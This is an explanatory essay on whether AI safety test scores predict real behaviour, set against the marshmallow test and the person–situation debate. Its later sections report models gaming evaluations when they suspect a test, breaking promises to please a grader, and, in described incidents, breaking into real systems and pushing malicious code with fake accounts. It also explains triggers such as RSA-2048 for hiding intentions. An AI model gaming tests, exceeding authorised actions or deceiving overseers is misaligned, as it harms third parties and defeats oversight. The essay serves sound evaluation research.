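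Later studies disagree about how strong the link between capability and safety is. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, put 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, from flattery to sabotage. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the rest, and a single component accounted for 60 percent of the variance. Among the 19 models with a published capability index, the correlation between this component and the index was .72, which Petrova and Burden take to mean that capability explains about half of the component's variance. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models turn to dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about .10 between safety and a ranking based on users' votes for the better of two answers.

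In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) combined two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA, into a capability score. It correlated at .60 with success at simulated retail tasks, but at −.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −.16, but the data were too few to establish that the link had really weakened.

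After controlling for capability, Wang and colleagues found one strong link between safety tests. AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, correlated at .72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence for a fairly narrow disposition. None of their other safety scores correlated detectably with the outside behaviors they checked, though with about 20 models they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

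Another way to control for capability is to compare a model with itself across languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages, giving 100 combinations. Attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on a general knowledge exam in the same language, with a correlation of −.47. The study then subtracted each model's average and each language's average, leaving only whether a model was unusually good or bad in a particular language. The correlation fell to −.03. Skill in a language may still matter, but the original correlation isn't evidence that it does.

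### Shared developers and training data

In Petrova and Burden's ranking, three of the top four models came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the bottom three came from Mistral. Any other habit that Anthropic trains into its models and Mistral doesn't, such as writing in short paragraphs, would therefore correlate with good behavior across this group. Petrova and Burden similarly acknowledge that their general component may exist only because developers train for many good behaviors at once.

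Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam scores still differed in safety depending on which company made them. After controlling for capability, the company accounted for roughly 34 percent of the remaining differences in rank on the blackmail scenarios and 57 percent on the jailbreaks.

Researchers can check for a developer effect by looking for the same correlation among models from one company, or by removing one company at a time and recalculating. Wang and colleagues used the second method on the correlation between AgentHarm and a test of whether models recognize harmless behavior as harmless. The correlation was .02 for all 18 models but ranged from −.22 to .39 depending on which company they left out.

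Company names don't always reveal which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared models' internal numbers and showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. When the internal numbers are secret, researchers can compare outputs instead. One method for doing this is PhyloLM, described in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models.

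### Refusing, and failing to understand

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers generally measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions. A model that refuses almost everything will do well on two such tests even if it can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Scores on the two tests will then correlate, but the correlation doesn't show that either test measures good judgment.

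Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that a model could raise its average safety score by refusing more requests indiscriminately. Tests of harmless requests can expose this. The researchers compared the results of eight safety benchmarks, using 134 models for the correlations. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at .89. Both correlated negatively, between −.67 and −.77, with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

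Whether this counts as confounding depends on the claim. A bank that only wants to know whether a model will refuse to help with fraud can use the score, regardless of why the model refuses. But the bank can't assume from the score that the model will answer customers' legitimate questions about fraud.

Some scoring methods also reward a model for labeling everything unsafe. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is .527, so such a model scores .69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

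A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand what to do. In the marshmallow test, the experimenter made sure each child understood the rules before leaving the room. AgentHarm gives a low harm score to a model that refuses a harmful task, but also to one that tries the task and fails. If the criterion has the same flaw, weak models will look safe on both. The safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 30 percent on GPQA's hard science questions. It also labeled 96 percent of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe. We can't tell from its AgentHarm score alone how much of its apparent safety came from refusing and how much from incompetence.

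Testers can separate unwillingness from inability by counting refusals and failures separately, and by giving the model a harmless task with the same steps. If the model fails at the harmless version, its failure at the harmful one is little evidence about its willingness. Testers also have to decide how to count unusable answers. On InjecAgent, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, the share of usable answers ranged from 39 to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores twice, counting every unusable answer first as safe and then as a successful attack.

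### The AI judge

Many tests produce more written answers than people can grade, so researchers use a language model as a judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) reviews evidence that such judges favor their own answers, longer answers and text they assign a high probability. If one judge grades both the test and the criterion, a model that writes long answers may get higher marks on both.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three AI judges graded 2,500 answers from 25 models, and 151 people graded a sample of those answers. The AI judges' ratings of each model's wordiness correlated at .87 with its average word count, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

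Contreras also compared the ratings with the models' descriptions of themselves. On responsiveness, which roughly means engaging with the user and adapting to them, the self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with the human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting didn't weaken the correlation with the AI judges' ratings. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant and comes from a single test with 25 models, so it needs to be replicated. Still, a study with only AI judges would have found a much more encouraging result than one with human judges.

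A second judge from a different company is a useful check. When Wang and colleagues regraded the blackmail and jailbreak answers this way, the new scores correlated at .97 and .98 with the old ones. *CyclicJudge* (2026) notes that a panel of judges can average out their different biases. But agreement within the panel cannot reveal a bias that all its members share. Detecting such a bias requires human ratings or an outcome that needs no judge, such as whether the model deleted a file.

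Petrova and Burden checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, against people on 50 scenarios, and the scores correlated at .84. However, the judge and the people often gave different reasons for their scores. The same judge also graded all 37 behaviors, so any leniency toward a certain style would have made the behaviors look more closely related than they are.

### How much 12 models can show

Many comparisons of AI models include even fewer subjects than the 35 children behind the best-known Stanford correlation. For a correlation of .57 among 12 models, Fisher's method gives a 95 percent interval from about −.01 to .86, so the true correlation could be strong or absent. For a correlation of .30, about the size of the link in the larger marshmallow replication, a study would need at least 44 models for the interval to exclude zero.

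Among 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only .02 between how well a model did on AgentHarm and how well it recognized harmless records. Among their first seven models, the correlation had been −.64, which suggested that training a model to avoid harm made it too suspicious. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least .5 in either direction.

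Asking each model more questions makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models being compared. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from different subjects. When there are very few independent models, it recommends treating comparisons between them as descriptions of those models only.

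When AI models are related, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models tested. *Independence Tests for Language Models* examined 21 models that came from six originals. Developers made the rest by training copies of those six a little further. If all the copies of one original behave alike, testing another copy adds almost no information.

*GYROval* (2026) gives a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for how much such resemblance inflates the uncertainty of an average:

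1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of models in each family and ρ is how much members of a family resemble one another, from 0 for no special resemblance to 1 for identical scores. The same formula works roughly for a correlation if ρ is the product of the resemblances on the two measures. For 12 models in four families of three, with a resemblance of .7 on each measure, ρ is .49 and the formula gives 1.98, so the 12 models provide about as much information as six independent ones. The interval for a correlation of .57 becomes −.45 to .94. If scores were identical within each family, the 12 models would provide only as much information as four.

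The effect appears in Wang and colleagues' strongest result, a correlation of .72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. If the 19 models were independent, Fisher's method would give a confidence interval of about .38 to .89. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole companies instead of single models, the interval widened to .17 to .97.

Models from different companies also have a lot in common. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers to open-ended prompts in 13 languages, and in 12 of them different models' answers were more alike than different people's. Less variety among the models makes it harder to find out why they differ, and a future model may fall outside the range anyone has tested.

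### Changing one ingredient

AI developers can copy a partly trained model, give the copies further training that differs in one ingredient, and run the same tests on each. Since the copies start out identical, differences in developer, earlier data and initial capability can't explain any difference in their results. This is close to raising the same child in both a rich home and a poor one, which researchers can't do.

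In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training. They tested each copy in three fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and averaged the rate of misbehavior over the three.

| Further training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
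| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations achieved this with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas. To find out why, Kutasov and colleagues produced the conversations again, leaving out one step at a time. Misbehavior rose to 19 percent without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the company's written principles. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised it only to 2 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

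Training involves some randomness, so two models trained the same way may still differ. Anthropic repeated a related experiment with four random starting points. Its researchers first trained models on different documents about the values behind certain cheese preferences, then taught all the models those same preferences. The models later showed different values when choosing among books or means of transport. A researcher who looked only at the cheese training would have expected them to behave alike.

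Such experiments can also check the test itself. If many different ingredients change both the test score and the criterion without changing capability, the two probably depend on a common disposition. If an ingredient changes the score but not the criterion, a developer can improve the score without improving the behavior it is supposed to predict. This kind of evidence is expensive, and outside researchers usually can't get it for a leading company's models because they have neither the partly trained models nor the training data.

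### Training on the test

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on dilemmas similar to the test nearly eliminated misbehavior on the test, but it did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit that covered many other situations. A model trained on advice conversations did better on an older version of that audit, even though its training looked much less like the test.

The same difference appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a nearly identical score without that training. Yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

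Training a model on the test scenarios can improve its score and little else, just as coaching a child to wait can. A low blackmail rate might have predicted general good behavior well among older models, whose developers had never trained on such scenarios, but such training influenced the new model's score. Anyone using the score therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues prefer to keep a test unlike anything in the training data, so that an improvement on it is evidence of a broader change.

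## How the subject's beliefs about the test change the result

A test score depends partly on what the subject believes about the test. A child who doubts that the second marshmallow will come has little reason to wait for it. An AI model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would with a real user. Like training on the test, that recognition can raise the model's score without improving its behavior elsewhere.

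### A broken promise about crayons

In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) gave children a reason to trust or distrust an adult just before the marshmallow test. They randomly divided 28 children, aged three and a half to nearly six, into two groups of 14. Each child began with an art project, for which the researcher put a jar of worn crayons on the table and said the child could use them now or wait for a new set of art supplies. The jar was so hard to open that every child waited. After two and a half minutes, the researcher brought children in one group a tray of exciting supplies, but apologized to children in the other group, said there weren't any after all, and helped them open the jar. The researcher then kept or broke a second promise, about stickers, in the same way.

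In the marshmallow test that followed, the children who had received what the researcher promised waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds before tasting the treat. The others waited an average of 3 minutes and 2 seconds. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of the 14 in the second. Children in the comparable Stanford condition, who had no such experience beforehand, had waited about 6 minutes on average.

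With so few children, the size of the effect is uncertain. In one group 64 percent of the children waited the full time, compared with 7 percent in the other, and a 95 percent interval for that gap runs from about 22 to 77 percentage points. Even 22 points is a large effect for two small disappointments. Richard Aslin, one of the researchers, had expected waiting times to differ by perhaps a minute, according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*.

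A little arithmetic shows why a doubtful child might eat at once. Suppose a marshmallow is worth 1 to the child and sitting alone for 15 minutes costs c. Let p be the chance that the researcher brings the second marshmallow, and s the chance that someone takes the first one away and brings nothing. Eating now gives 1. Waiting gives, on average,

2p + (1 − p − s) − c = 1 + p − s − c

so waiting is worthwhile only if p is greater than s + c. If nobody will take the first marshmallow and the wait feels as bad as losing a third of one, a child who puts the chance of a second at 90 percent should wait, and a child who puts it at 20 percent should eat. These two children could have exactly the same self-control.

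Doubt about timing can have a similar effect. According to Medical Xpress' *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013), University of Pennsylvania psychologists Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argue that people can sensibly change their minds partway through a wait if they don't know how long it will last. For example, an adult might usually come back within two minutes, after one minute on average, but take half an hour one time in five. At the start, the child can expect to wait about 7 minutes. After two minutes without the adult returning, the child can expect to wait another 28. A child who gives up then may have correctly concluded that most of the wait is still ahead.

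### Trust or willpower

A broken promise might also upset a child, which might reduce the child's self-control. Kidd and colleagues looked for this by measuring smiling, fidgeting and apparent contentedness during the first 30 seconds of the wait, and found no consistent difference between the groups. However, these rough measures would miss some kinds of discouragement.

Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, avoided the problem by not disappointing their subjects, who were adults answering questions online about imaginary money. In the first experiment, 78 people read about a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character, then made choices such as $40 now or $65 in 70 days from one of them. Participants were less willing to wait for money from the untrustworthy character. But since everyone had read all three descriptions,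 some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to see. The second experiment therefore showed each person only one character, with a computer-generated face designed to look more or less trustworthy.

For each of the 138 people in the second analysis, the researchers estimated a discount rate k, which measures how quickly a reward loses value as it moves into the future:

value now = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

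At a discount rate (k) of 0.02, for example, $20 in 50 days is worth $10 today, and a higher k means less patience. People who had read about the untrustworthy character had higher rates than the rest, but there was no detectable difference between those who had read about the trustworthy character and those who had read about the neutral one. Distrust seems to make people less patient, but more trust than usual may not make them more patient. How trustworthy people found the character correlated only weakly with their patience (the 95 percent interval was .02 to .36), and choosing between hypothetical dollars is very different from waiting in front of a real marshmallow.

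Yahya (2021), in *Breaking Beyond the Borders of the Brain*, instead treats trust as one of the causes of self-control, as a calming room might be. A child whom an adult has just let down would then actually have less self-control in the test room. The experiments can't easily distinguish this from the child calculating whether waiting will bring the promised reward. In either case, the adult's reliability affects the score, so the score can't purely measure a trait the child brings to every situation.

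Children's habits also affect how long they wait. Kaichi Yanaoka and colleagues compared children in Japan and the United States in *Cultures Crossing* (2022). The Japanese children waited longer for food than for a wrapped gift, and the American children did the opposite. Japanese children are used to waiting to eat until everyone has food, while American children are used to waiting for birthdays and Christmas to open presents. A test with marshmallows would have made the Japanese children look more self-controlled, and a test with presents would have reversed the order. Rebecca Koomen and colleagues tested pairs of children in which both had to wait for either to get a second treat. Children waited longer when their partner had promised to wait too.

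These findings weaken the test's validity as a measure of self-control. A short wait may be a sensible response to doubt, or a sign that the child has had little practice at waiting for that kind of thing. Kidd and colleagues note that their data don't make self-control irrelevant. They deliberately changed the children's beliefs, which shows that beliefs can affect waiting times but not how much beliefs varied in the original studies. Beliefs may have varied less there because the Stanford experimenters first taught the children that ringing the bell would bring the adult back, which gave every child some evidence that the adult kept promises.

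How long a child waits could still predict later outcomes even if it depends on whether the child trusts the promise. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a habit of expecting broken promises may affect how a child's life turns out, which would fit the later finding that waiting was associated with social support.

### When a model suspects a test

For an AI model, the doubt is more often about whether the situation is real. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. (Saying that a model believes something means only that it answers and acts as if that thing were true.) The marshmallow test had no close equivalent to this problem. The children knew that an adult had set up the situation, but few four-year-olds would have guessed that anyone was assessing their character.

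Suspicion breaks the link between test and deployment when two conditions hold: the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and it suspects one more often in tests than in use. If q is the share of conversations in which the model is suspicious, its overall rate of misbehavior is

q × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − q) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose two models both misbehave in 1 percent of conversations when they suspect a test and in 10 percent when they don't. The older model suspects a test in 5 percent of test conversations, so its overall rate of misbehavior in testing is 9.55 percent. The newer one suspects a test in 95 percent, so its overall rate is 1.45 percent, and it looks more than six times as safe. But if both models suspect a test in 5 percent of real conversations, both will misbehave in 9.55 percent of them.

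If the newer model were just as suspicious of real users, the test would correctly predict its behavior. A high rate of suspicion in tests therefore doesn't by itself show that a test is misleading. Some models state during real use that they are in a simulation, so the rate in deployment isn't always near zero.

### How researchers detect suspicion

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read its chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer or act, and count how often it mentions being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models, summarized its testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent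 of cases. The model may not have believed it was being tested, but a tester could hardly assume that it took those scenarios at face value.

Other models have shown lower rates of test awareness, but on different tests, so the figures don't form a single trend. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, gives rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some experimental models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

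Reading the chain of thought misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so researchers can also ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that, in a set of simulated hacking tasks, Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 2 percent of runs but identified that purpose 45 percent of the time when asked. The true rate of suspicion during the task could be between these figures or outside them, because asking about a task's purpose may make the model think of one it had not considered. The gap was even larger for Claude Opus 4.6. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, that model correctly identified 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed any awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent,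 so someone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

A third method compares tests with real traffic. Researchers can mix test scenarios with real conversations and see how well the model tells them apart, or measure how often it voices suspicion in each. This measures the difference in suspicion that matters for a forecast, but it requires real conversations, which outside testers seldom have. OpenAI's method of simulating deployment from past conversations tries to make that difference small.

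Some developers also look inside the model for patterns of activity associated with thoughts about grading. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, one such monitor found these patterns in around 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this is why outside evaluators need access to models' internals.

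### Hubinger's argument

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger asks what testers must assume to rely on each kind of test. Tests of what a model can do are easier to trust because testers can first train the model on the task. If the model could do the task but was holding back, the training should push it to stop.

In reinforcement learning, where a grader rewards successful attempts, a model might never make the attempt that would succeed, leaving nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this exploration hacking. If testers instead train the model on worked examples like those in the test, the model would have to control how the training changes it in order to resist. This is called gradient hacking, and Hubinger expects it to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

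Neither kind of training helps test what a model tends to do. If testers train a model to deceive people, they can't learn from its deceptions whether it would have deceived anyone by default. They have to observe its behavior without that training, but a model that is aware of the test can fake this behavior because the test doesn't penalize faking. Hubinger therefore thinks such tests are trustworthy only if there is some independent reason to believe the model isn't gaming them.

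More realistic tests would not fully solve this, because a model can sometimes check for something that testers can't produce. Hubinger borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has revealed. Anyone given the primes could confirm them with one multiplication, but testers can't supply them. A model that behaved well until it saw the primes would pass every test, whatever it planned to do afterwards. It would also behave well in nearly all of its real work, so the example shows a logical limit more than a likely failure. In a less extreme case, a model might wait for some other sign that is common in real use but hard to fake.

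Hubinger concludes that testers will eventually have to understand how a model works internally, and wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to measure such understanding reliably. Hubinger's argument is strong against the claim that good test results rule out a model that is deliberately hiding its aims. It is weaker when testers have found only that a model suspects it is being tested. For its suspicion to mislead them, the model would also have to work out what they want to see and then change its behavior accordingly.

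### Suspicion without a change in behavior

A model can mention testing in its reasoning without this affecting what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to the final action. To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior, researchers have to change that suspicion and see whether the behavior changes too.

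In one small experiment, two successive models responded very differently to being told they were in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a programming task on which models often cheated. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior barely changed Claude Fable 5.1's rate of cheating, which went from 57 to 53 percent, but cut Claude Fable 5.2's from 34 to 7 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The added line may also have reminded the models to behave well. Still, a reassuring result for one model can't be assumed to hold for the next.

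Hobbhahn's talk offers evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers suppressed models' awareness of being evaluated and less common when they added it. This is better evidence than comparing runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it wasn't, because a crude scenario might both reveal the test and make the harmful choice look unattractive. But interfering with a model's internal activity can have side effects, so the size of the change is only a rough guide to the effect of ordinary suspicion.

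The result also depends on what the model suspects. A model that thinks testers are judging its conduct has a reason to be careful, so Järviniemi and colleagues expect this belief to make misbehavior look rarer in tests than it is in use. They expect misbehavior to look more common when a model thinks everything around it is fake, because it may decide that nobody can get hurt. In their simulated hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated. It tried to attack an outside party in 32 percent of runs, although the task did not allow this even in a simulation.

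### What the model thinks its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied another belief that can affect a test. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

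To test whether a model was influenced more by its grader or its developers, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite, and in the other's, these preferences were swapped. If both copies did what the grader wanted, the grader's preferences had more influence than the developers'. The documents never described how an AI had responded, so the copies couldn't imitate an example from them.

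The researchers didn't just state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because the model might not believe the statement, or might recognize that it was being tested and do what it thought the testers would approve of. They also had to include someone whose wishes differed from the grader's, because in early trials that mentioned only one party, models tended to assume that everybody else wanted the same thing.

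The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either a grader, OpenAI's leaders or users. The method mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its programming task only by using it.

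| Stage of training | Broke the promise when grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers compare such results using odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. At the early stage, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the model believed the grader wanted the task done, and at the late stage they were about 68 times as high.

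A test that inadvertently suggested honesty was under scrutiny could have made the late model look very trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a scenario about falsifying records. The model also increasingly sided with the grader on programming style during training, although this trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The findings cover unfinished versions of one model on a limited range of tasks, so they don't give a rate for the o3 that OpenAI released. They do show that a model's honesty in a test can depend heavily on a belief the test doesn't measure.

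### Real systems that a model treats as simulated

Models that mistake real systems for part of a test have already caused damage, though most worries about evaluation awareness concern models that recognize a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly kept working on their tasks. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

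These models had been given false information, so the testers were partly at fault. But false information can't fully explain a model's behavior if the model stops believing it and carries on. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that one older Claude model continued its attack after it began to suspect that the target was real. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That is reassuring about past incidents, but it doesn't show how often models make this mistake, because few of those transcripts would have given a model the chance to make it.

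A separate incident in July 2026 allowed a closer look at the role of belief. The UK institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as simulated.

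Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the model's attack. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it about the situation.

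After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Changing the children's beliefs changed how long they waited, but giving Mythos 5 extra information changed only its answers to questions, not its actions. Its statements that people were simulated may therefore have been excuses for what it was already doing. The model's invalid arguments also support this reading. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favored the conclusion that the owner was simulated.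 They call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a strong tendency to complete tasks, but they couldn't examine the training data, which might confirm the cause.

They also gave eight models 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason stated for holding back |
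|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be too difficult. It might do worse where attacking is easier.

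The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it had, but they were also much more likely to recognize an alignment evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations. A more direct test would change what the newer models believe about the exercise and measure how often they attack. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method of training copies of a model on opposing documents could do this for many dispositions besides the wish to please a grader.

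## The person–situation debate

A subject that takes a test at face value may still behave differently elsewhere. Psychologists have argued for about a century over how much people's behavior carries over between situations. Trait psychologists think people have traits, which are broad, lasting dispositions, such as honesty or sociability, that appear in many situations. Their opponents, the situationists, think behavior depends mostly on circumstances. Much of the argument concerns cross-situational consistency, the extent to which people who show a behavior more than others in one situation also do so in another.

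### Honesty tests for schoolchildren

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed a five-year study of children's character at Teachers College, Columbia University. *Studies in the nature of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928) describes how the team gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, seemingly without risk of being caught. In one test, the children answered questions and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly recorded the answers, then returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another test, children had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a high score was practically impossible without peeking. Other tests let children exaggerate their results in an athletic contest or pocket a coin left in a puzzle box.

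If honesty is a broad trait, children who copy answers should also be more likely than others to exaggerate their sports results. They were, but only slightly. Different tests of honesty correlated at about .23 on average. Repeating the same kind of test gave much more consistent results. Copying from an answer key correlated at about .8 with copying from a key six months later.

Some of the weakness could come from noise, because unreliable tests correlate poorly even when they measure the same thing. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If every test had a reliability of .8, the corrected correlation would be .23 / .8, or about .29. If the reliability were only .5, it would be .46. Even then, honesty in one situation would only roughly predict honesty in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty and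 deceit are "specific functions of life situations" rather than unified traits.

A weak general disposition could still run through all the tests. Maller, a member of the team, looked for one with a method devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman. If a single common factor is the only reason four tests correlate, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their separate correlations with that factor. It follows that

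r(1,2) × r(3,4) = r(1,3) × r(2,4)

because both sides multiply the same four numbers. Maller did find a common factor in the character tests. A correlation of .23 between tests is what we would expect if each of them correlated at .48 with general honesty, since .48 × .48 = .23. So the same figure fits both a situationist description, in which one kind of cheating hardly predicts another, and a trait description, in which every test is a poor measure of something real.

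### Mischel's ceiling

Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* turned this old question into a long dispute. Mischel reviewed earlier research and argued that personality measures seldom correlated above about .30 with what people did in a particular situation, and that behavior in one situation predicted behavior in another no better. With the possible exception of intelligence, he wrote, nobody had demonstrated highly general consistencies in behavior, and "the concept of personality traits as broad dispositions is thus untenable." Critics of trait research began calling .30 the "personality coefficient," and some later put the ceiling at .40.

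Mischel also ran the marshmallow experiments, which began at about the time the book appeared. Oddly, his test became the popular proof that willpower is a lasting trait. The detailed results fit his book better, since longer waiting times correlated with higher SAT scores only when the treats were in view and the experimenter gave no advice.

*The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter by the trait psychologist David Funder in a W. W. Norton textbook, divides the situationist argument into three claims. The first is that personality measures can predict behavior only up to a low limit. The second is that situations therefore matter more than traits. The third is that people are therefore wrong to see so much consistent character in one another, a mistake that situationists call the fundamental attribution error.

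A correlation of .30 accounts for 9 percent of the variance in behavior (.30 squared), but the situation doesn't account for all of the other 91 percent. Some of that is measurement error and chance, and some comes from particular people reacting in their own way to particular situations. Researchers have to measure the situation's effect separately because the correlation doesn't show how large it is.

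### Putting situations on the same scale

In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer took some of the best-known experiments in social psychology and converted the differences between situations into correlations. The original researchers had mostly reported whether those differences were statistically significant.

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling someone that a dull task was fun | Change in attitude to the task | −.36 |
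| How much of a hurry people were in | Helping a stranger | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping in an emergency | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obeying orders to give electric shocks | .42 |
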